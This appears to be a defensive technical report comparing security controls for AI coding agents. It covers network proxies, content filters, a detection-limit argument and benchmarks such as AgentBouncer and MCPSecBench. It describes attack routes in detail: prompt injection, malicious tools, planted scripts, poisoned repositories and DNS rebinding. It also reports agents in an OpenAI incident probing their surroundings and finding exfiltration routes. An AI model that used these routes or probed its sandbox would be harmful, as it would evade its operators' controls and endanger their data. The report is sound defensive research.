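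Limiting the package server's own connections takes more work but would have addressed the central weakness at OpenAI. The server would still need to check destinations itself. OpenAI's timeline includes a request that Artifactory made to its own internal interface on 12 June, which would not have passed through a firewall around the server. A registry that accepts uploads could also be used to send data out unless the proxy permits only downloads. In May, OpenAI's separate web cache passed requests that created a repository on Hugging Face, in an experiment unrelated to the later attack.

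Cutting off all network access is probably safest for a task such as running existing tests, but it can make other tasks impossible. OpenAI found that its agents probed their surroundings more often when tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. The effect may be specific to models trained to be unusually persistent, as the main model in the incident was. Still, an operator who removes network access should install what the task needs beforehand and let the agent report that it cannot finish.

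Human approval lets an agent reach hosts that nobody listed in advance, but it slows the agent down. In Ghosh's system, a connection to an unlisted host waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it, and a sandbox can have at most 16 such requests pending. This works when a developer is at her desk, but the system would refuse those connections if the agent ran overnight with nobody to approve them. The operator of an overnight agent therefore has to predict which hosts it will need.

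Ghosh reports that all 13 end-to-end checks passed, including checks that requests to the cloud metadata address were refused and that a secret was injected correctly. Automated tests with unusual inputs found nine problems, which the project fixed. These are the developer's own tests of an early version, which does not yet use Firecracker's jailer. They show that the controls can work together in one product, but they do not measure how many ordinary coding tasks fail because of them.

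## Why content filters miss attacks on infrastructure

Network controls restrict where a request can go, regardless of the text that led to it. Many agent products also use content filters, and some rely mainly on them. A content filter is a rule or classifier that judges the text of prompts, tool descriptions, tool calls or tool results. It may well catch a bug report that tells the agent to send out passwords, but it is a poor defence against most of the flaws described so far because the text it reads often contains no sign of them.

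### What each kind of filter reads

| Filter | What it reads | When it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt classifier | The user's request, sometimes with documents or tool results | Before the model answers |
| Tool-call classifier | A tool's name and arguments, often with the original request | Before the tool runs |
| Trajectory monitor | The prompt, tool calls and tool outputs so far | Usually before each new call |
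| Command pattern list | The characters of a command or file path | Before the command starts |

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) tested two filters on a coding agent: a trajectory monitor called Drift and a pattern list called AgentSpec. Drift writes a plan from the user's request and checks whether each tool call fits it. AgentSpec compares each call with rules that people wrote in advance.

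Microsoft's documentation lists four points at which its Foundry guardrails can scan an agent's text: the user's input, a tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool points are still in preview and work only if the operator configures them. An agent's own guardrail replaces the one on the underlying model, so if the operator leaves the tool points out of the agent's guardrail, tool calls and responses are not scanned, even if the model's guardrail is stricter. With all four points switched on, Foundry scans the tool call and the response but not what the tool does to files and network connections in between.

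Prompt Shields, a classifier within the same system, looks for attempts by users to override the model's rules and for instructions hidden in documents. Microsoft's list of what the classifier scans includes user input and tool responses but not tool calls. To handle false alarms, Microsoft suggests exempting trusted sources or recording detections without blocking them. However, the guardrail overview does not offer the record-only option for agents, and exempting a source is risky because a tool server can change after the operator decides to trust it.

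Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4, a classifier that reads a conversation and labels the latest message safe or unsafe. One of its 14 categories is abuse of code interpreters, which includes attempts to escape from a container, so it could flag a message in which an agent writes out such an attempt. But its conversation format has only user and agent messages, with no place for a record of what a running program did.

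Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies permission rules to tool calls. According to Anthropic, a classifier reviews actions in place of the user in auto mode. A University of Vermont guide distinguishes the permission rules, which Claude Code checks before a tool runs, from the sandbox, which the kernel enforces on shell commands and any processes they start. Lecture slides from UT Austin make the same distinction and describe forbidden command patterns as guardrails against accidents. The sandbox does not cover Claude Code's built-in tool for reading files, so a permission rule has to keep that tool away from the developer's login keys.

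Adding checkpoints does not necessarily change what a filter reads. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification defines eight points at which software can apply a policy, beginning with the agent's configuration at startup, but the check just before a tool call still reads the tool's name and parameters.

### The argument and what supports it

The argument against relying on content filters rests on one claim about filters and several about attacks. Some of these claims follow from definitions, and others depend on evidence.

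| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A content filter's verdict depends only on what it reads | Logic, from the definition of a filter |
| Some attacks send nothing through the model | Documented flaws |
| Some attacks leave the same text as harmless use | Documented flaws and experiments |
| In some attacks, a name or path leads somewhere else after the check | Documented flaws |
| If attack and harmless text are identical, a filter stops both equally often | Logic, from the detection limit below |
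| Current filters miss a large share of such attacks | Measurement, on a few sets of test attacks |
| Such attacks are common in practice | No good measurement yet |

One documented flaw shows that a kind of attack exists, but not how often attackers use it. There is little research to help estimate that, since few of the papers Hossain and colleagues reviewed dealt with flaws in tools or sandboxes.

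### Attacks that send nothing through the model

Even an accurate filter on an agent's prompts and tool calls misses a DNS rebinding attack, because the attack bypasses the model and the filter receives no input. It also misses calls to the tool server from another program on the laptop, or from a stranger on the internet if the server requires no login.

Chu states more generally that a defence that reads only one layer of an agent system does not improve detection of an attack whose payload is entirely in another layer. Chu adds that a rational attacker will choose a layer that has no defence.

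Chu concludes that the payload changes nothing the defence reads, because the two layers have no content in common. This also requires assuming that a payload in one layer has no effects in the other, which is not always true. If a rebound page deletes a file in the developer's project, her agent may get an error message when it next looks for the file, and a trajectory monitor could read that message. Chu's result therefore holds only for attacks that leave no such trace. Even when an attack does leave one, it may appear only after the damage is done.

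### Attacks that look like harmless use

Joos and Pradel give their agent a tool called validate_patch, which correctly checks whether a proposed code change is well formed but also deletes a system file that stores group passwords. The deletion doesn't appear in the prompt or in the agent's call, which looks like any other request to check a change, and the output contains only the expected result.

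The attacker can also hide harmful code in the project's tests. The developer's agent then runs that code with its usual test command. A pattern list could block the command, but then the agent could not run any tests.

A filter that treats unfamiliar tools as suspicious would stop some attacks, since an attacker's tool has its own name and description. But it would also block every legitimate tool on the day of its release, and it would miss malicious code that arrives in an update to a familiar tool.

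### Attacks that change after the check

A filter approves a name, such as a file path, web address or script name. Symbolic links and DNS rebinding can change what that name refers to before a program uses it, without changing the text the filter approved.

The problem extends beyond filters that read text. To save time, Joos and Pradel's own defence requires approval to run a script only once per task. If an attacker then overwrites the script, the new version runs too. But the defence also checks what a script does while running, so the new version would still need approval to delete a file or contact another machine.

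Checking after the action avoids this problem but may come too late. Joos and Pradel also tested AgentSentinel, which monitors events on the machine and stops a program that does something unsafe. It detected the deletion by validate_patch and stopped the tool, but the file was already gone. A dependable check has to happen before the action and apply to the exact file or address that the program will use. For example, a proxy can pin an address before connecting.

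### The limit on detection

The information a filter receives sets an exact statistical limit on how well it can tell attack inputs from harmless ones. Let D be the detection rate, the share of attack inputs the filter flags, and F the false alarm rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags. A useful filter has a high D and a low F.

The limit depends on how much attacks differ from harmless inputs, as measured by the total variation distance (TV). *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) defines TV as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. TV is 0 if every text is equally likely in attacks and in harmless use, and 1 if no text occurs in both.

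"The filter flags this input" is one such event. It has probability D for attack inputs and F for harmless ones, so the gap between D and F cannot be larger than the largest possible gap:

D − F ≤ TV

The best possible filter reaches this limit. *Information-Theoretic Thresholds for Planted Dense Cycles* (2024), a mathematical paper on detecting hidden patterns in random data, uses a standard theorem, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, to show that the lowest achievable sum of the miss rate and the false alarm rate is 1 − TV. Because the miss rate is 1 − D, this is the same limit in another form. A better classifier can come closer to the limit, but exceeding it requires additional input.

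If malicious and harmless calls to a tool look exactly alike, the total variation distance (TV) between them is 0, so a filter's detection rate (D) cannot be higher than its false positive rate (F). A filter that refuses 70% of these calls to stop 70% of the attacks also blocks 70% of the harmless calls.

Over several calls, the filter hurts the developer more than the attacker. If it allows each call 30% of the time, independently of the others, a developer's task that needs two calls gets through only 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). An attacker who can try twice and needs only one success gets through 51% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.7).

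Most filters face a mixture of recognizable attacks and attacks that look harmless. Suppose 30% of attacks contain text that never occurs in harmless use, such as an order to send out passwords, and the other 70% look just like harmless calls. The total variation distance (TV) between attacks and harmless calls is then 0.3. A filter with no false alarms can catch at most 30% of the attacks. To catch 90%, a filter would have to refuse about 86% of harmless calls.

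In Joos and Pradel's experiment, one AgentSpec rule refused every command that started Python. It blocked every attack that used a malicious script planted on the machine, but it also stopped the agent from running its own short scripts and tests. In the validate_patch case, a version of Llama Guard that judged tool calls prevented the deletion only because it refused 31 of 39 harmless calls, so the agent never reached the malicious tool.

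The limit applies to a particular set of attacks, which attackers can change. If a filter recognises one wording, an attacker can switch to another that is closer to ordinary use, which lowers TV. A filter's score on a fixed set of test attacks therefore does not show how well it would perform against an attacker who has studied the filter.

### Objection: a filter can catch the text that starts the attack

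Many attacks on tool servers begin with text planted for the model to read. In the Windsurf case, a hostile web page led the agent to change its own list of tool servers. A filter that detected the planted instructions could have stopped the attack at that point, without any information about the software flaw.

Some attacks do leave suspicious text, as this objection says. In Joos and Pradel's tests, Drift cut the success rate of commands inserted into the task description to about a third, while malicious tools succeeded every time. Filters are also one of the few defences against attacks in which every tool works as designed, such as the theft from private GitHub repositories.

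Planted text does not have to look like an attack. Microsoft's list of the hidden instructions that Prompt Shields looks for in documents includes commands to steal data, commit fraud or spread malware. The earlier bug report that used an odd search string to attack the history search fits none of the listed categories well, and genuine bug reports contain similar requests.

A monitor can even help the attacker. In one group of Joos and Pradel's tests, planted text presented a malicious script as a required check before the real work. The monitor, Drift, added the check to its plan and then required the agent to run it.

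Content filters can catch attacks that depend on openly hostile instructions, but they miss DNS rebinding and malicious tools with accurate descriptions, because neither needs planted text.

### Objection: a filter could read more than text

The most successful objection is to the claim about what a filter reads, because a filter could also read a tool's code, network requests or system calls. Extra information never lowers TV and often raises it considerably.

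Joos and Pradel point out that, at the level of system calls, installing a package and sending stolen data to an attacker can both appear only as a connection to some address. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can usually tell them apart.

A filter that scans code can find flaws only in the code it is given. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes CodeShield, which searches code written by a language model for insecure patterns in eight programming languages. CodeShield could flag a dangerous script that the agent has just written, but it would not cover the code inside a third-party tool unless the operator also scanned the tool, which is usually impossible when the tool runs on a remote server.

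Joos and Pradel's own defence, AgentBouncer, reads system calls. The kernel pauses each relevant call while AgentBouncer decides whether to allow it. Fixed rules and earlier decisions settle nearly all of them. A language model judges whether each remaining action is safe and needed for the task. When validate_patch tried to delete the password file, AgentBouncer blocked only that action, and the agent then finished its task.

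Some harmful actions still look ordinary at this level. The input to AgentBouncer's model showed that a program was trying to write to the shell's startup file, but not what it was trying to write, and 5 of 20 attacks of this kind succeeded. An attacker can also leave code that does nothing during the agent's run but runs later in an automated build.

AgentBouncer also covers only actions that start with the agent's own tool calls, which excludes requests from a web page that uses DNS rebinding. It assumes the kernel is secure, so it isn't designed to stop kernel exploits. Its model reads the user's request, the tool call and the agent's stated reason for the call, and planted text can influence all three.

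This objection therefore refutes the claim that no automatic judge could detect a malicious tool, but it doesn't show that filters reading only prompts and tool calls could do so. If a program can stop individual system calls, it can also make many decisions without a language model. For example, a fixed rule can protect a password file from every test script. Joos and Pradel used a model because fixed rules alone also blocked most of the agent's legitimate work.

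### Objection: models will improve

Better models will probably make better filters. A stronger classifier may detect oddly worded bug reports, or tool calls that don't quite fit the task, that a weaker one would miss. This helps only when attack text and harmless text differ in ways the weaker model missed. If they are the same, the limit on D − F holds for every model. A better filter also doesn't help against attacks that send nothing through the model, because it has nothing to inspect.

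Improvement can also change what a filter reads. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026) studied programs that AI agents had written to play games, manage a simulated online service and compile reports. The agents also wrote checks meant to raise an alarm if something went wrong. When the researchers changed the environment, the checks missed at least half of the resulting failures in four of five domains.

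Changing the checks' alarm thresholds did not make them reliable. Adding checks on other recorded data removed most of the misses, even when those checks were chosen at random. The strongest agent also did much better once it knew that its checks were the only way to call it back for repairs. In one game, its new programs missed 6% of failures instead of 69%. Three weaker models given the same information still missed at least 84%.

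These failures were accidental, so the study does not measure how well a filter resists an attacker, but it suggests that a capable model helps most when it can decide what to examine. A future agent might read a tool's source code before using it, or query the operating system for the files a test script has opened. Its operator would first have to give it access to that information and a way to stop an action before it takes effect.

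## What benchmarks show about defences

AgentBouncer, the defence that reads system calls, can detect what a tool does and stop it. Joos and Pradel compared it with several of the filters described above, measuring how many attacks each prevented and how much ordinary work the agent still completed.

### Attack success and task success

Defences need to be judged on both attack success rate and task success rate, because either number alone can make a useless defence look excellent. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that take effect. The task success rate is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes with the defence switched on. A defence that refuses every tool call has an attack success rate of 0%, but it also prevents the agent from fixing the developer's date parser. With no defence, the agent completes as many tasks as before, but attacks also succeed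 as often as before.

An attack can also fail for reasons unrelated to any defence. *MCPSecBench* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on several AI applications that use tool servers. One attack exploited a command injection flaw in a server. Against an application built on an OpenAI model, it failed in all 15 attempts, each time for technical reasons such as a missing file and never because the model refused. With a defence called MCIP switched on, the model refused 80% of the attempts, yet the attack's success rate rose to 13.3%. A reader who saw only the success rates would conclude that the defence had made things worse.

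### A test with 340 attacks

Joos and Pradel drew 85 attack goals from RedCode-Exec, a public collection of risky code, by taking five variants from each of 17 of its 25 categories. The goals include stealing a file, changing a system setting and giving an attacker remote control. They paired each goal with a task from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from GitHub projects with hidden tests that check the repair. The agent tries to fix the bug while the attacker tries to achieve the goal by one of four routes.

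| Route | What the attacker supplies |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text in the task description that tells the agent to run a command first |
| Malicious tool | An extra tool that does what it promises and also carries out the attack |
| Planted script | A script already on the machine, and text that calls it a required check |
| Poisoned repository | Code in the project that runs when the agent starts the tests |

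The team tried each of 85 goals through four routes, making 340 attacks. All ran in isolated containers, with decoy files and attack servers that the team controlled. The agent program was mini-swe-agent, which can run any shell command, and the model was GPT-5.6 Luna. The team used software to check each attack's effect, such as a changed file or a request reaching the attack server. This is more dependable than asking another model to read the record.

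The six baselines were an agent with no defence, the pattern list AgentSpec, the trajectory monitor Drift, the event monitor AgentSentinel, and two setups of Llama Guard 4. One setup checked the prompt once before the agent started, and the other checked every tool call.

### How AgentBouncer reaches a decision

When a tool tries to open a file, start a program or contact another machine, AgentBouncer looks for an existing answer before it consults a model. It first checks whether the model has already judged the same request during this task. If not, it checks a list of 60 fixed permissions for routine actions, such as starting a standard system program. Finally, it checks whether the model has approved the file's entire folder.

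If none of these settles the matter, the model weighs how necessary the request is against how safe it is. It refuses an unsafe request however necessary it seems, and a request that is less clearly necessary must be more clearly safe. An agent can therefore write a scratch file to a temporary folder even when it is unclear whether it will need the file.

A refused request fails with an ordinary permission error, so the tool can often carry on. The agent receives a note about the refusal. Network requests go through a proxy that decrypts them and shows the model the full address and content. In one attack, a script tried to read a configuration file and send it to an outside server. The model allowed the read on three of the four routes, since reading that file does no harm by itself, but blocked the sending on all four.

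### The results

The attack figures below cover all 340 attacks. The other two columns come from runs of the bug-fixing tasks in which nobody attacked.

| Defence | Attack success | Task success without attack | Harmless tool calls that the defence made fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% | Not applicable |
| Llama Guard on prompts | 84.1% | 75.3% | Not applicable |
| Drift | 83.5% | 67.1% | 1.0% |
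| AgentSentinel | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| AgentSpec | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| Llama Guard on tool calls | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.25% |

Llama Guard, when applied to tool calls, let through almost as few attacks as AgentBouncer (39 compared with 36). But because of the detection limit, the agent guarded by Llama Guard fixed only one of 85 bugs.

Small differences in task success mean little. AgentSentinel leads AgentBouncer by three bugs, and the undefended agent did slightly better under attack (74.1%) than when not attacked (71.5%), presumably by chance.

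A developer under attack wants the agent to fix the bug and the attack to fail in the same run. Joos and Pradel do not report how often both happened, but their totals give a minimum and a maximum. With AgentBouncer, the agent fixed the bug in 254 of the 340 attacked runs, and the attack failed in 304. Both must therefore have happened in at least 218 runs (254 + 304 − 340), or 64%. For AgentSentinel, the range is 40% to 66%. The maximum is 59% for AgentSpec, 16% for Drift and 4% for Llama Guard on tool calls. AgentBouncer's minimum is just below AgentSentinel's maximum and above the maximum for every other defence.

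The routes show where each defence fails. These are attack success rates.

| Defence | Prompt injection | Malicious tool | Planted script | Poisoned repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama Guard on prompts | 50.6% | 100% | 87.1% | 98.8% |
| Drift | 34.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AgentSentinel | 16.5% | 50.6% | 25.9% | 42.4% |
| AgentSpec | 5.9% | 89.4% | 0% | 20.0% |
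| Llama Guard on tool calls | 0% | 12.9% | 15.3% | 17.6% |
| AgentBouncer | 12.9% | 7.1% | 15.3% | 7.1% |

The text filters generally did best against prompt injection, where the attack appears in text they scan. AgentBouncer did worst on the two routes that put the attacker's text into the task description, where a plausible explanation made its model more likely to accept a doubtful request.

AgentSentinel's figure is rather generous. In 24 attacks, the full damage happened even though AgentSentinel killed the program responsible. In another 37, it acted after part of the damage was done, for instance when some of the stolen data had already left. Joos and Pradel count those 37 as blocked. If partial damage counted as a successful attack, AgentSentinel's rate would be about 45%.

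### What happened with fixed rules alone

Joos and Pradel tested how much the model contributes by removing it and refusing everything that the 60 permissions did not cover. No attack succeeded. Without an attack, the agent fixed seven of the 85 bugs (8.2%), although it could not save any changes to files. The seven fixes counted because the benchmark accepts a patch, a text listing the proposed changes, which the agent could write without editing the project.

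Joos and Pradel say this illustrates that fixed rules cannot cover everything an agent needs to do in open-ended work. The example is weak because the 60 permissions did not include write access to the project folder. Anyone who sets up a sandbox for a coding agent would grant that access first, and NVIDIA's mandatory controls are designed for agents that have it. With that one addition, the agent could have saved its repairs, and the rules would still have protected password files and system settings elsewhere on the machine.

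None of the six baselines is an ordinary sandbox with sensible fixed rules, so it is unknown how many of the 340 attacks such a sandbox would have stopped. This comparison matters most to many defenders, because they already have such a sandbox and want to know what a model in the loop would add.

A defence that considers what the user asked for would probably improve on fixed rules alone. One developer may ask an agent to change her shell's startup file, while for another any such change is a sign of attack, and a fixed rule has to treat both cases the same way. Joos and Pradel accept that fixed rules may be enough for work that follows a known pattern.

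### Delay, cost and the attacks that got through

A bug-fixing task produced about 28,000 requests. The fixed permissions settled 96.7% of them and earlier decisions settled another 3.3%, which left an average of 7.8 for the model. Joos and Pradel estimate that one task would have cost about $13 and taken more than 25 hours if the model had judged every request.

As built, AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent in model costs to tasks that otherwise took about a minute. AgentSentinel called its model 64 times per task and added four and a half times as much delay. A developer waiting for the result would notice even AgentBouncer's delay, but it hardly matters for an agent that works overnight.

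AgentBouncer refused at least one request in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but almost none of those calls failed as a result. In the attacked runs, about four-fifths of the false alarms involved the system's list of user accounts. File-listing commands read this list to show the owner's name, and show a number instead if they cannot read it. A defence that can only allow or refuse a whole tool call would have lost the output of these commands.

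In 11 of the 17 attack categories, no attack got past AgentBouncer. Most of the 36 successful attacks were steps that are not clearly harmful, such as reading a possibly sensitive file and doing nothing further with it, so a stricter definition of an attack would have lowered the count. Two succeeded because earlier decisions were too broad. In one, the model had approved access to a folder of system information for a harmless command, and a malicious tool later read a different file in that folder.

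Joos and Pradel repeated the test with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as both the agent's model and AgentBouncer's. Attack success fell to 7.7% and task success rose to 87.1%, so the approach does not depend on one company's model. But because both roles changed together, the result does not show how well DeepSeek would work as a judge for an agent running on a different model.

### Which part of the system stopped the attack

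An attack success rate does not show whether the model refused the attacks or the software around it blocked them. The difference matters if an operator later switches to another model. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, recorded everything that passed between agent programs and their models, and sorted each attack by what had stopped it.

| Outcome | Share of 900 runs |
|---|---|
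| The model refused, or did only the harmless part of the task | 50.1% |
| The model began the harmful part and then stopped of its own accord | 13.8% |
| The model complied, but the agent program blocked the action | 9.1% |
| The attack succeeded | 27.0% |

In each attack, an agent with a valid login used A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, to send another agent tasks meant to get it to install a harmful program. Han tried three versions of the attack on three agent programs (Hermes, OpenClaw and Claude Code), each with five models, and repeated every combination 20 times.

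The division is useful because an attack can fail even when the model goes along with it. When Kimi K2.7 Code ran inside OpenClaw, the model went along with one version of the attack every time, but OpenClaw's restrictions always stopped it. The same attack succeeded against the model in all 20 runs inside Claude Code and in 35% of runs inside Hermes. An operator who credited the model with stopping the attack and moved the model to another agent program would have lost the protection.

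The agent programs rarely determined the outcome, partly because a model that was refused often tried another way to get the same result. A restriction on one tool therefore helps only if it also applies to the others, which supports NVIDIA's advice to enforce such rules in the operating system.

Han also found that a short warning can greatly reduce attack success. Hermes marks messages from other agents as untrusted and tells the model not to follow instructions inside them. When Han replaced this warning with a neutral sentence, attack success in one combination rose from 0% to 60%. Adding warnings to tool descriptions cut attack success from 95% to 0%, and adding them to stored memories cut it from 35% to 0%.

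These effects are probably smaller elsewhere. Han chose the combination in which Hermes differed most from the other programs, and the replacement sentence described the message as "routine", which may have made the model less cautious. Claude Code had no built-in A2A support and therefore no warning of its own, so its 45% attack success rate is hard to compare with 12% for Hermes and 24% for OpenClaw.

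The larger gap is that the test does not measure task success. Its four outcomes cover only attacks, not legitimate requests, so a warning that made an agent refuse every message from other agents would score perfectly. The warnings are easy to add and worth trying, but their effect on legitimate requests will be unknown until someone repeats the test with legitimate messages mixed in.

An AI agent classified each run twice from its record. Its two verdicts agreed in 89.6% of cases, and a person decided the rest. On a sample of 90 runs, the agent matched human verdicts about 94% of the time. That error rate is too low to explain the differences between the three programs.

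### Defences made for tool servers

Benchmarks for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) mostly count successful attacks. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a study of where defences belong in MCP systems, compared earlier works on MCP security. It found that MCPSecBench partly addresses defences, while others, including MCP-SafetyBench, do not organise their analysis around them.

Yang and colleagues ran 17 types of attack, 15 times each, on Claude Desktop, an OpenAI-based application and the coding assistant Cursor. They then added two defences. MCIP was made for MCP, and Firewalled-Agentic-Networks (FAN) for agents in general. On average, MCIP stopped 17.9% of the attacks and FAN 28.9%.

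Both averages cover only 11 attack types, because neither defence could detect any of the other six. Over all 17 types, the averages would be about 12% and 19%. FAN's 11-type average includes two zeros, which lower it, for attack types that the team lists as outside its scope. On the nine types it does cover, FAN stopped an average of about 35% of attacks.

The effect also varied greatly between applications. With MCIP switched on, the success rate of one form of data theft fell from 100% to 0% on Claude Desktop but stayed at 100% on Cursor. Yang and colleagues credit MCIP itself with stopping 4.4% of these attempts across the three applications, and explain that the models also refused more on their own when a defence was present. Han draws the same distinction between what the defence blocks and what the model refuses, and it means that part of the protection would change with the model.

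MCIP nearly doubled the cost of a round of tests on Claude Desktop, from 41 to 76 cents, and quadrupled it on Cursor. FAN added little cost. The benchmark measures how often an application refused an attack but not how often it completed legitimate work, so an operator cannot tell from these results whether either defence would leave the agent usable.

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) restricts the tool server instead of reading messages. Each server comes with a list of the permissions it needs, like a phone app. The user approves particular folders and web addresses, and a container and a firewall enforce those limits. This fills a gap in the developer's set-up, where the history search runs outside the agent's sandbox and can open any of her files.

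The team first wrote a server that steals a login key. The server could read the key but not send it when its network access was blocked, and could not read the key when its file access was restricted. They then tested AgentBound on 14 malicious or vulnerable servers from two public collections. They report that it stopped eight, failed to stop five, and stopped some of the attacks in the last one.

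The attacks that got through used only the access the server was allowed. One was an SQL injection in a server that needed its database, so stopping it required checking the argument as well as restricting the server. Another used a poisoned tool description with instructions to redirect payments made through a different tool. This attack didn't need access to any forbidden file or address.

Bühler and colleagues conclude that AgentBound prevents every attack on system resources that goes beyond the server's permissions, which is close to true by definition. How tight the permissions are in practice matters more. The researchers wrote them by hand during the test for ten of the 14 servers, knowing that each server was a security exercise. An ordinary user would know less about a new server when approving it.

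They also built a generator that drafts permission lists from a server's code, and tried it on 296 popular servers. They asked developers to check 96 of the lists, but most did not reply. The headline accuracy of 80.9% is based on 21 clear answers, of which 17 were favourable. In a separate comparison with hand-written lists for 48 servers, 28 of the generated lists matched exactly. Most of the differences were permissions the generator had left out. A missing permission would stop a legitimate function from working, so this comparison is the nearest the study comes to measuring task success.

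The delay is small. Servers took a few hundred milliseconds longer to start, and each operation afterwards took less than a millisecond longer.

### Reasons for caution

Joos and Pradel designed AgentBouncer, chose the attacks and adapted the rival defences. They had not released their code or data with the paper, so nobody else could repeat the test. Drift was built for agents with a small set of known tools, and they had to rework it for an agent that can type any command. AgentSpec's rules were for an agent that writes Python, so Joos and Pradel translated the rules into shell commands. They also made AgentSpec refuse automatically where it could have asked the user. A real user might have allowed the harmless Python commands, which would have raised AgentSpec's task success, or might have approved an attack out of fatigue.

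The comparison favoured AgentSpec in one way, because its rules were written with the RedCode-Exec attacks in mind. It may be less effective against other attacks. AgentBouncer's fixed permissions contain no bans on known targets, but the instructions to its model name password files and login keys as sensitive. Any defender would do this, but it also helps against several of these attacks.

None of the attackers in these studies adapted to the defence. Joos and Pradel drew their attacks from an existing collection, and Han kept each procedure fixed, although a real attacker could respond to the agent's replies. An attacker who had studied AgentBouncer would choose attacks it tends to miss, and would probably succeed more than 10.6% of the time.

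AgentBouncer and AgentBound both assume the kernel is secure. Neither was tested against the kernel exploits that agents used in SandboxEscapeBench, which tests models rather than defences. Running either defence inside a virtual machine would limit the damage from a kernel exploit, but these studies did not test that combination.

Small samples also make the results less certain. Joos and Pradel tested one agent program. Han ran each combination 20 times, and seeing no successful attacks in 20 runs is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 16%.

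### Rebinding, protocol kits and outbound proxies

MCPSecBench includes DNS rebinding, which succeeded in every attempt with all three applications. Yang and colleagues mark both defences as not applicable to this attack, which is expected because the defences read an agent's messages. The identical results are weak evidence about the applications, because the outcome depends on the tool server's Host check, and the benchmark has no run with that check switched on.

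A server log printed in the study shows the page's requests reaching the server, which returned "not found" errors. The log doesn't prove that the page could call a tool, but the benchmark's definition required only that the page reach the server.

MCPSecBench also attacks mcp-remote, the client with the flaw CVE-2025-6514, and succeeds every time, but it does not test the repaired version for comparison. None of these studies compares the official MCP SDKs with each other, or one SDK before and after its DNS rebinding fix. Defenders can test a server for the Host header check without a benchmark, because the check is deterministic and a single request with an unrecognised hostname in that header shows whether it is present.

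There is some evidence that outbound proxies help. In 100 attacks that used the network, AgentBouncer's model misclassified the connection to the attacker as safe twice. AgentSentinel's model, which does not receive the web address or content of a request, made that mistake 32 times. AgentBouncer's proxy, which decrypts traffic, probably accounts for much of the difference, but the systems differ in other ways too, and Joos and Pradel did not test the proxy by itself.

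AgentBound's firewall stopped two servers that had switched to an attacker's address. It filters by IP address, so it cannot distinguish between two websites that share one. In 2026, OpenAI's agents found that data could leave through DNS lookups and that a permitted package server would pass requests on to the internet. None of these studies reports testing either route.
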